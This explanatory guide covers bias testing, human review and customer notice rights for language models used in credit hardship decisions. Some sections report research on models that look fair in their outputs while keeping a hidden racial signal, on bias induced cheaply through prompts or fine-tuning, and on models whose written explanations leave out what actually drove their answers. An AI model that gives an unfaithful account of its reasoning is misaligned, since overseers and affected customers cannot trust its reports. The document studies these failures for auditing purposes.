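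That division assumes that the test letters resemble group B's real requests and that staff pass on the model's bias unchanged. The issuer can check the rest by comparing customers with similar cases, such as those who lost a similar share of their income and sent the same documents. Ferrara describes a version of this for rankings from a model whose workings are hidden. The method removes from both the ranking and the record of group membership whatever the legitimate features predict, then tests whether the remainders are still related.

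Somebody has to decide which features it is legitimate to adjust for when comparing groups. If group B's customers more often do casual work and have no payslips, requiring payslips may cause the unfairness, and adjusting for documents would hide it.

The approval rates could also be equal even though the model penalised group B's names, if group B's requests were stronger on average. Ferrara describes a related case, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the totals match. He proposes training a second model to predict customers' groups from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is using different reasons for different groups.

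### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

A company whose model fails testing may be able to find another that works as well and treats groups more evenly. Two models can each be wrong about a different 10% of customers. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this predictive multiplicity. The company can choose the model whose approval rates differ less between groups.

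Engineers retrain a conventional scoring model many times with different random starting points or samples of the data, discard versions below a set accuracy, and pick the remaining version with the smallest gap between groups. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) found that this sometimes reduces disparity on new data without reducing performance. They also proved that searching for a lower-disparity model without losing performance is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent a useful search in practice.

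The improvement has to hold for customers whose data nobody used in the search. Laufer and colleagues show why with a deliberately absurd rule that memorises the old data, approving exactly the people who turned out well, and approves everyone in a second set of data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates on the second set, but it is useless for deciding on new applicants.

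Sceptics ask when a company may stop looking for a less discriminatory model, since another retraining might always find a better one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The company states what it costs to train one more model and how much a smaller gap between groups is worth. After each round, the method calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from another. Once that improvement would be worth less than the cost of training, the company can stop and show the calculation to a court or its own compliance team. On public credit and housing data, the expected gain per new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten.

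That certificate covers only the retraining procedure the company chose. It can't rule out a fairer model built on better data or trained to predict something more relevant.

The issuer probably can't retrain its supplier's language model, but it can compare different models, wordings of the instructions and ways of presenting a letter. The option with the best result may just have been lucky. Suppose the issuer tries 20 wordings that all have a true gap of 2.6 points, testing each on a separate set of 1,000 letters. The best would typically appear to have a gap of about one point by luck alone. The issuer could discover this by retesting that wording on new letters.

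### Is choosing by group outcomes itself unequal treatment?

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues against such searches. It concludes that even a race-neutral choice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had scored better. The FTC makes a similar argument about credit. Some customers do lose when a company changes models because of racial statistics, since the new model may reject a white customer whom the old one would have approved.

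This argument is a weak objection to fixing a paired gap, in which the model refuses a request signed with one name and grants the same request signed with another. The model is already treating people unequally, and making it give both requests the same answer corrects that without aiming for any racial balance.

Choosing a model because its overall approval rates are closer across groups is harder to defend, but there are good arguments for it. The new model applies the same rule to everyone, and when several models are equally accurate, no customer has a claim to the one that a random starting point produced. The company can also choose before anyone applies, whereas the New Haven firefighters had already taken their exam. The Office of Legal Counsel itself says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect can support a strong inference that the original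 practice is a pretext for discrimination, so a company that finds such a model and rejects it also takes a risk.

The reply weakens as the company gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap, and it fails if the company sets a different cut-off for each group. Even if accuracy is equal, the opinion's language about motive could apply to the company's choice. The safest changes are made for reasons that don't depend on group totals, such as removing names before the model reads the letters or dropping a document that doesn't help establish need.

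The opinion is about employment. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. The FTC also says that its statement does not override state law, but that complying with state law won't necessarily prevent federal action. A national card issuer could face objections from a state over its seven-point gap and from a federal agency over how it closed the gap.

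Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing. Giving up paired tests would be a mistake, because they check for different treatment of individuals, which both federal agencies still say they oppose.

### Models that pass while retaining internal bias

Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma gave nearly even results for Black-named and white-named mortgage applications. They also measured activity inside the model and found that the difference between the two groups grew through most of its layers, the successive stages of processing, before almost vanishing in the last one. The model seemed to keep a racial signal and then suppress its effect on the answer.

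To test whether the signal could affect decisions, the researchers amplified it and added it back at different layers of the model. At some middle layers, this turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-named applicants into refusals. Reversing the signal for Black-named applicants who had been refused rarely produced approvals. Differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect, so the model was not just reacting to any change of name. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, approvals for Black-named applicants were the easiest to reverse. Meta's Llama 3.1 stopped giving coherent answers under the same treatment, so the test was inconclusive for that model.

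Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough. Their interventions were much stronger than anything in a customer's letter, so they don't show that Gemma treats ordinary applicants unfairly. But the researchers also produced racial gaps in more ordinary ways. An automated search found instructions that caused racial bias without explicitly asking for it, and a small amount of extra training, costing less than a dollar, had a similar effect. The practical danger for the issuer is that a model can pass a test with one set of instructions and fail after a manager adds a line about preferring "established" customers.

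Suppressing the internal signal does not reliably make a model's outputs fairer. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of language models that make recommendations, reduced a measure of hidden gender bias in two Qwen models by a factor of three to eight, but found that this kind of intervention can make the outputs more sensitive to gender. By contrast, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) narrowed the gap between paired cases with no loss of accuracy. Internal tests can show that a model's fairness is fragile, but a company still has to test the model's answers after any repair.

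### Evidence from a supplier that will not share its data

To run a paired test, a company needs permission to submit its own cases, a usage limit high enough to submit thousands of them, and a model version that stays the same during the test. It doesn't need the supplier's training data. It also doesn't need to know any real customer's group, because the tester chooses the names that suggest each group. Protecting trade secrets therefore doesn't fully explain a supplier's refusal to give this access.

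The supplier's own tests can add to this evidence if the company asks for the right details.

| What to request | How the company can use it |
|---|---|
| The exact use, instructions and version tested | To judge whether the results apply to its own decisions |
| The number of pairs, and how many favoured each group | To calculate the gap, its interval and McNemar's statistic itself |
| All groups and signals tested, including those with poor results | To find untested groups and allow for multiple comparisons |
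| The number of candidate models compared, and results on unused data | To detect a winner that was merely lucky |
| Written notice before any change of model | To repeat its tests before customers are affected |

A supplier can provide all of this without revealing any customer records. The two counts of disagreements are the most useful. If a supplier reports "no significant difference" after 200 pairs, the company can work out that the test would have missed a 2.6-point gap about 72% of the time. An approval ratio from another client is much less useful, because that client has different customers and perhaps a different cut-off.

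If the supplier considers even these details confidential, an independent tester can examine them under a secrecy agreement and give the company the results. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could also require suppliers to show that adding demographic signals inside a model does not systematically change its decisions. Such evidence would be welcome, but a company that reaches the model only through an online service can't check it and shouldn't accept it in place of a paired test on its own letters.

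If a supplier offers neither access to its model nor evidence that it is fair, the model remains unvetted, even if the supplier's marketing claims it is fair. The company can buy a different model or, if it can't switch immediately, let the model approve requests and have a person decide every case it would refuse, using the original letter. This protects customers from wrongful refusals by the model, though one group may still get approvals faster than another.

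## Having a person review the model's output

Human review means that a person with the authority and information to change a decision examines the model's output. Many arrangements that companies call human review don't meet this definition. Even a company that sends every proposed refusal to a reviewer still has to decide what she reads, whether she sees the model's answer first, and how to check whether she catches mistakes.

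### Which cases a person sees

Suppose reviewers at the invented card issuer need six minutes to read a hardship letter and its documents. The table compares four ways to choose which cases they review, again with invented figures.

| Cases reviewed | Number a month | Hours a month | What this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 20,000 | 2,000 | Errors that tired or hurried reviewers overlook |
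| Refusals only | About 6,400 | 640 | Wrongful grants, including favouritism towards one group |
| Uncertain cases only | 3,000 | 300 | Errors the model makes consistently |
| A random sample | 500 | 50 | Errors in the other 19,500 cases |

Reviewing every case properly would take about 13 full-time employees. If the issuer assigned three, they would have 81 seconds per case, which is too little time to read a six-page letter. They would also see long runs of correct recommendations, and it is hard to keep looking for errors when they are rare.

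Reviewing only refusals focuses effort on the decisions where a mistake does the most harm, but it can hide unequal treatment. If the model grants weak requests from group A and refuses equally weak ones from group B, reviewers see only the requests from group B, and each refusal looks justified.

Some companies have people review only the cases that are difficult for the model. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But those cases are hard to identify. The issuer could run each letter through the model twice and have a person review any letter that gets two different answers. That would catch many borderline requests, but a model that refuses every letter written in halting English would give the same answer both times and look certain.

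Reviewing a random sample directly protects very few customers, but it is the cheapest way to measure errors. If reviewers find that 10% of 500 recommendations are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. For hardship requests, it is probably best to review every refusal before telling the customer, and to review a random sample of grants as well.

### Deciding before or after seeing the recommendation

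A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the model's recommendation gives the company a second opinion. If she sees the recommendation first, she may just look for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. In their experiment with 199 people on a nutrition task, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them less.

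Having the reviewer decide before she sees the model's recommendation also saves almost no time, because she has to do the whole job herself. A faster option is to hide the recommendation in a random share of cases. Suppose the issuer's staff agree with the model 95% of the time when they see its recommendation and 83% when they don't. Seeing it raises agreement by 12 percentage points. The comparison can't show whether those extra agreements are correct, since the recommendation may reflect something the staff missed.

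### Experiments with biased recommendations

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier taken a timed addition test and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. Human-resources professionals earned more by choosing applicants who were good at addition, and bankers by choosing applicants who returned more money.

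The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 chose without help. Another 474 saw advice from a model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 saw advice from a model that used both. This model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers told the group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals without advice favoured women and Germans. With the neutral model, the preference for women disappeared. With the biased model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the biased model as readily as the neutral one, despite the warning.

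The participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. The biased model still changed whom they favoured, so a company can't assume that staff who often disagree with a model are removing its bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington found much closer agreement in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the résumés for quality, which may explain why the advice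 had so much influence. Advice could have a similar influence on people reviewing borderline hardship requests.

Neither experiment involved decisions about real customers. The Commission's study comes closer, because half of its professionals worked in banking and chose borrowers. But only a few euros were at stake, and nobody could appeal or complain.

Explaining the model and giving people practice may not be enough either. In an experiment described in an article in The Parliament Magazine, people who used an algorithm over several rounds did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations, even when given an explanation of how it worked. The article argues that EU law should require tests of human oversight.

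### Reviewers who reduce bias and reviewers who add it

The same article mentions child-welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) measured how such corrections affected racial disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of possible child neglect or abuse, and workers decide which ones to investigate. Over four years, following the model alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in investigation rates. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the workers said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for things the model couldn't take into account.

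These workers could draw on information and experience that the score didn't reflect. The issuer's reviewers, by contrast, usually read only a summary, so they may have less information about the customer than the model uses.

Reviewers also have their own preferences. In the Commission's experiment, German and Italian professionals said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues found that personal preferences affected choices about equally with and without a model, so fair advice did not remove their effect. Among other problems, Massachusetts alleged uncontrolled staff overrides at the student lender Earnest.

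The issuer can look for this by recording the direction of every reversal. Suppose its records show the following.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends granting | 9,660 (69%) | 3,900 (65%) |
| Staff change refusal to grant | 400 | 110 |
| Staff change grant to refusal | 260 | 230 |
| Final grants | 9,800 (70%) | 3,780 (63%) |

Here the model's recommendations differ by four percentage points between the two groups, and the staff widen the gap to seven. They reverse 9% of the model's refusals in group A but only 5% in group B. There may be a good reason for this, such as documents that arrived after the model processed the letter, so the issuer needs to read the reversed cases as well as count them. If there is no good reason, replacing the model would leave almost half the gap in place.

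Clear rules for when to override the model would help reviewers. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Commission's professionals, participants asked for more guidance on when to reject a recommendation and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A manager who praises fast processing and never mentions wrongful refusals is therefore in effect telling reviewers to put speed first, whatever the written policy says.

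### Rapid denials at Cigna

The best-known allegation of review in name only concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents ProPublica obtained. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. Doctors could then sign denials for mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

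Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, did not use AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

The last point is fair, but a patient may still receive a bill she expected her insurer to pay. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less here, because a doctor can approve a list of codes without reading the files just as easily as a language model's recommendations. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong or whether denials affected one group more than others, but they make it very unlikely that doctors were considering each patient's circumstances. At the same speed, one person could get through the card issuer's 20,000 monthly requests in less than seven hours.

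### Colorado's standard for meaningful review

A Colorado law defines "meaningful human review" in enough detail to serve as a checklist. The law applies this standard only to reviews that customers request, but companies can also use it for routine reviews.

| What the law requires of the reviewer | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve, change or override the decision | Whether the software lets her override without a manager's consent, and how managers treated people who did |
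| Consideration of relevant, available primary evidence | Whether access logs show that she opened the customer's letter and documents before deciding |
| Training to conduct the review | What the training covered, when she took it and how she did on practice cases |
| No defaulting to the system's output | How many known errors she catches, and how often she agrees when the recommendation is hidden |
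| Enough information to understand the output | Whether she can explain the tool's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors in a sample case |

A reviewer's formal authority may have little effect if the reviewer has to complete 40 cases an hour. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required companies to protect reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. It would also have barred, where feasible, the person who made the original decision and that person's subordinates from reviewing it. An auditor can look for pressure on reviewers in targets, bonuses and messages from managers.

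The issuer's current arrangement would probably fail the requirement to consider primary evidence, because a summary of the customer's letter isn't primary evidence. The August draft would also have barred automated decision tools from assisting in the review, but that ban might not have covered the summariser, because the law has an exclusion for summaries. The primary evidence requirement doesn't have this gap.

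The last requirement, that a reviewer know the principal factors behind an output, is difficult to meet with language models because a model's written reasons may leave out what influenced it. The August draft said developers should, as appropriate, give instructions for determining those factors, so an auditor can ask the supplier for these instructions and test them on a few real cases.

The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. That is weak evidence, because a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision. A reviewer who agrees with the model may still have reviewed the decision meaningfully.

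Crenshaw complained in October that the rule on human review was still more prescriptive than the statute, which he said required only a trained person with authority to override. The statute requires more than that, including primary evidence and enough information to understand the output. His objection is stronger against the draft's additions, such as the reviewer's place in the management hierarchy.

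Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. Under the adopted text he quotes, a recommendation is still presumed to have influenced the decision if the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". He writes that the evidence needed to rebut this presumption includes how much time the reviewer had. A record that the reviewer decided before opening the recommendation would be useful evidence, though the presumption could still apply if she was free to change her mind afterwards.

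How much a person is involved in a decision also affects a separate right under Colorado's privacy act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that customers can opt out of profiling in decisions about lending, housing and similar services. A company must honour the opt-out if its process is solely automated or only "human reviewed". If the process is "human involved", which requires more of the person, the company may refuse as long as it gives the customer certain information.

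### Testing reviewers with known errors

The issuer's staff accept 95% of the hardship model's recommendations. Careful reviewers would do the same if the model were right 95% of the time, but so might people who click "accept" on nearly everything. To tell the two apart, the issuer needs cases with known correct answers. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

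Suppose the issuer mixes 200 wrong recommendations into its reviewers' ordinary work over a month, and the reviewers overturn 30 of them. The catch rate is 30/200, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. Even at the top of that range, reviewers would miss about 79% of the errors.

Combined with the acceptance rate, this result can show whether review is making decisions better or worse. Let *w* be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of all recommendations that staff overturn. Staff correct *cw* of the recommendations and spoil *r* − *cw*, which are the correct ones they overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only if *cw* is larger than *r* − *cw*, or

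*w* > *r* / (2*c*) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6.

So if the model is wrong less than about 17% of the time, the issuer's reviewers add more errors than they remove. For example, if it is wrong 10% of the time, it makes 2,000 errors a month. The reviewers correct 300 of them but also reverse 700 right answers, leaving 2,400 errors.

Because the catch rate is uncertain, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%. The calculation also assumes that staff catch real errors as often as inserted ones, and it treats wrongful grants and wrongful refusals as equally bad. An issuer that cares more about wrongful refusals should do a separate calculation for them.

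The test should also include correct recommendations, because someone who overturned 15% of cases at random would also catch about 15% of the wrong ones. If the issuer adds 200 correct recommendations and staff overturn only eight (4%), they have some ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, though not much.

#### Protecting customers during the test

Closed cases are the safest material for testing reviewers. The issuer takes old hardship requests that its expert panel agreed on, changes the names and other identifying details, and attaches a recommendation that contradicts the panel's decision. Nobody is waiting for an answer to these requests, so a reviewer who accepts the wrong recommendation harms no one.

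The software must still block any letter, account change or report to a credit bureau for the inserted cases, using a list of case numbers that the test team keeps. Reviewers sometimes phone customers, so each case needs a contact number that reaches the test team. The issuer should try the arrangement with five cases before inserting hundreds, and leave all the inserted cases out of its approval statistics.

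Test cases also take time away from real ones. At six minutes each, 400 cases take 40 hours, and the issuer should add that much staff time so that customers in difficulty don't wait longer.

Staff should know that test cases appear from time to time, but not which cases they are. The results are better suited to judging the process than to disciplining individuals. If a reviewer receives 20 wrong recommendations and catches three, the 95% confidence interval around her 15% catch rate runs from about 5% to 36%, so she could be among the best or the worst on the team.

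#### Choosing errors that reveal the cause

The inserted errors should resemble the model's real ones. If every test case is an obvious error, such as a refusal for a customer who enclosed proof that she is in intensive care, the measured catch rate will be higher than the catch rate for real errors. The issuer can copy the kinds of error that its panel found when it tested the model on past requests.

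It can also choose errors that show why reviewers miss them. Suppose that in 100 of the 200 wrong recommendations the summary contains the fact that proves the model wrong, and in the other 100 only the original letter does. If staff catch 28 of the first 100 and two of the second, they need to open the letters. Asking them to be more sceptical of the model will do little for the second kind of error, because the summary leaves out the evidence.

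The issuer can also use inserted errors in its paired test of staff, to learn whether reviewers catch wrongful refusals more often for one group. Suppose it inserts 200 wrongful refusals with names typical of group A and the same 200 with names typical of group B. If reviewers catch 40 in group A and 20 in group B, the gap of ten percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Hiding customers' names would be an easy first remedy, as long as reviewers don't need them to check documents.

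After any such change, the issuer should repeat the test with new cases. If reviewers now open the letters but still miss most of the errors, they may have too little time to read the letters. The issuer can check this by giving some reviewers half as many cases.

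## Giving customers reasons, correction and appeal

A reviewer can check only what is in the customer's file. The customer often knows what is missing, but she can't point it out unless the company tells her that it refused her, why it did so, and what information it used.

Suppose Dana, a customer of the invented card issuer, lives in Colorado and stops work after an operation in January 2027. She writes to ask for lower payments and encloses her hospital bill. The hardship model recommends refusing her, and the employee who checks the recommendation agrees after reading only a summary that leaves out the bill. Dana then applies to the issuer for a small loan to cover her rent, and the issuer refuses that too, using a conventional scoring formula. She has different rights after each refusal.

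### The notice

If the lender refuses the loan or worsens its terms, US credit law requires it to send the customer an adverse action notice. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, the lender has 30 days to notify her once it has the information it normally uses. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the decision or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that it consulted a credit report is a separate duty and doesn't count as a reason.

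In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that the complexity of a model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and in a 2023 circular it warned them against simply choosing the nearest reason on a sample form. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it explained that it now issues guidance only where that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the notice covered 67 documents and did not dispute the content of any of them.

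Despite the withdrawal, Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons. Its commentary says those reasons must describe the factors a lender "actually considered or scored", with no exception for complex models. The 2026 amendments don't appear to affect this duty either. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, to disparate impact, discouragement and special-purpose credit programmes. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone therefore still can't write a lawful notice. Such a lender may be less likely to get caught, since the bureau also announced that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require.

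Federal law may not require a notice to Dana about the hardship refusal. Regulation B bans discrimination in hardship relief, but its definition of adverse action excludes actions and forbearance connected with a default or delinquency on the account. If she has missed a payment, the exclusion probably applies. If she is up to date, it is less clear whether asking for lower payments counts as applying for credit.

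Colorado's law fills much of this gap. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has adopted final rules that expressly cover both activities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer has 30 days to send Dana a notice explaining the decision, the tool's role in it, and how she can request more information and use her rights. The notice must be accessible to customers with disabilities or limited English. A lender that already sends federal credit notices may be able to adapt them instead of sending a separate notice.

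Under the August draft of the rules, a generic reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough of an explanation, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that a company would have broken the draft's disclosure rule if it could not explain how a tool influenced the decision. The final wording may differ, but a company that has never tested its model would struggle to explain the model's influence on a decision under any version.

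### Reasons from a scoring formula

With a simple scoring formula, an issuer awards points for each factor and refuses anyone whose total is below a pass mark. The issuer can't just tell Dana that she missed the mark. BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, a forum post, quotes the part of Regulation B that expressly rejects that reason.

The CFPB accepts two methods of choosing which reasons to give an applicant, and others that give similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and select the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

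| Factor | Dana | Average of those who just passed | Dana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Dana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 46 | 26 | 50 | 30 |
| Payment history | 60 | 71 | 11 | 95 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 40 | 30 | None | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 172 | | 220 | |

If the issuer gives two reasons, the first method produces debt and time in Dana's job, while the second produces payment history and debt. Either notice would be acceptable, but which one she receives might change what she works on over the next year. The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

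In more complex models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so no factor has a fixed number of points to compare. A common solution is to calculate Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose high debt alone lowers a score by 10 points, a short time in a job alone lowers it by 6, and the two together lower it by 30. Debt lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and 24 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 17. The short time in a job lowers it by 6 or 20 points, so its value is 13, and the two values add up to the full 30.

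These calculations describe what the model did, even if it made a mistake. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. If Dana's credit file contains a stranger's debt, for example, the method will correctly identify debt as the main reason for refusing her. That reason still helps Dana, because she knows what she owes and can see that something is wrong.

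### A language model's account of itself

A language model's explanation of a decision may leave out what actually changed the answer, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. The model can write a fluent reason for any decision, so a company might be tempted to paste one into the customer's notice.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave two models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A, and the models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers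 added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and some may report their reasons more accurately. But the 2026 study of loan decisions described earlier also found influences that did not appear in the models' reasoning, including an applicant's language proficiency.

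Suppose the hardship model gives "insufficient evidence of lost income" as the reason for refusing Dana. The issuer can test this explanation by changing her letter and submitting each version 20 times, because a single answer could be chance. In this invented test, the model refuses the original 18 times and a version with proof of lost income 17 times, which is no real difference. It refuses a version with the same facts but corrected grammar only six times. Her grammar affected the decision far more than the missing evidence, so a notice repeating the model's explanation would have led her to look for documents that wouldn't have helped.

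This method can test only the changes somebody thinks of, and two changes may have an effect together that neither has alone. It may be better to have the model extract facts from the letter, such as the income lost and the documents enclosed, and then apply a written rule to them. The reasons then come from the rule. The model could still extract facts less accurately for one group, but the issuer can print them in the notice, where Dana would immediately notice an error such as "medical costs: none".

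When an employee makes the decision, the federal commentary requires the reasons given to relate to what that employee actually reviewed. An employee who read a summary and clicked "accept" has few reasons of her own to give, and copying the model's text into the notice would hide that.

### Advice the customer can act on

If a lender rejects Dana's loan application and gives the reason as "debt too high", Dana still doesn't know how much debt would be acceptable. The lender could explain this by saying, "Reduce your debt by $2,000 and we will approve the loan." Researchers call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse. It is narrower than recourse in general, which also includes getting a decision corrected or being compensated for it.

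A lender with only two factors can work it out by hand. Let *I* be monthly income and *D* total debt, both in dollars, and suppose the lender approves anyone for whom

2*I* − *D* ≥ −1,000.

Dana has a monthly income of $2,500 from sick pay and part-time work, and debts of $8,000. Her score is twice her monthly income minus her debts, or 5,000 − 8,000 = −3,000, which is 2,000 below the pass mark. She could pay off $2,000, earn another $1,000 a month, or do some of each. A recourse method searches for the change that reaches the pass mark and is easiest for the customer to make.

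It is hard to define how much effort a change takes. If the method looks for the smallest change, measured as straight-line distance on a graph of income and debt, it will recommend earning $800 more a month and paying off $400. That satisfies the formula, since 2 × 800 + 400 = 2,000, but it is poor advice for someone recovering from an operation.

Some advice is impossible to follow, such as being older or having had a shorter hospital stay, so the method needs a list of things the customer can't change. It must also account for how the factors affect each other. If Dana has to borrow $3,000 for a car to take a job that pays $1,000 more, the extra income raises her score by 2,000 but the debt lowers it by 3,000, so she ends up further from approval.

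Even the debt advice is harder to follow than it looks. If her $8,000 is on a card that charges 2% a month, the first month's interest is $160, so a $200 payment would reduce the debt by only $40. If she paid $200 every month and spent nothing more on the card, she would need 35 months to bring the balance down to $6,000.

By then, the lender will probably have changed its model. If it has raised the pass mark from −1,000 to −500, Dana will be refused despite having done exactly what the lender asked. A lender can prevent this by promising to honour its advice until a stated date, or by recommending a larger reduction to leave a margin. A larger reduction takes longer, so the promise is usually better for the customer.

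US federal law requires companies to give reasons for a decision, but not advice on how to get a different one. Such advice plays a larger part in European law because of a case about a phone contract that cost ten euros a month.

### Access and correction

Dana has to see the data before she can correct a mistake. If a credit report contributed to the loan refusal, she can get a free copy from the agency that supplied it by asking within 60 days of receiving the notice, and she can dispute any errors, according to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*. Her rights may be different if the lender got the same information another way. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history.

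Colorado's rights cover more sources. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct it. Customers can demand corrections to facts but, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, not to opinions, predictions or scores. For instance, Dana could correct a record that wrongly listed her as employed, but not a model's prediction that she was unlikely to recover financially. If the prediction relied on the false record, the company should correct the record and run the prediction again.

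This right doesn't fit Dana's problem well. The summary contained nothing false, but it left out her hospital bill. If the issuer responds to her request with a copy of her letter, she will find it accurate and may conclude that the employee read it. She needs to see the summary, which the issuer's software deleted when the case closed. The issuer could fix this at little cost by keeping each summary with the case and sending it to any refused customer who asks for their data.

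California's rules also give customers access to information about a decision, including the tool's purpose, how it processed their data, what output it produced and how the business used that output. They don't add a right to correction, although the state's privacy law has a general one. A customer like Dana in California would probably get none of this from a card issuer, because financial data is exempt.

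### Reconsideration in Colorado and California

Dana can ask the issuer for a human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. PYMNTS reports that the final rules specify when a company can decline.

Any delay is hard on someone who can't pay her rent. The issuer can reduce the harm by suspending late fees, collection calls and reports to credit bureaus until it answers. It should also tell Dana what the first decision relied on and invite her to send new information, because otherwise she may send the same letter again.

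Where California's rules do apply, a business must, with some exceptions, let customers opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. An opt-out helps customers who already distrust the tool, but most people have no reason to use it before something goes wrong. An appeal helps more customers, as long as they know they were refused.

### Automated decisions in Europe and the UK

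Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision when it is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

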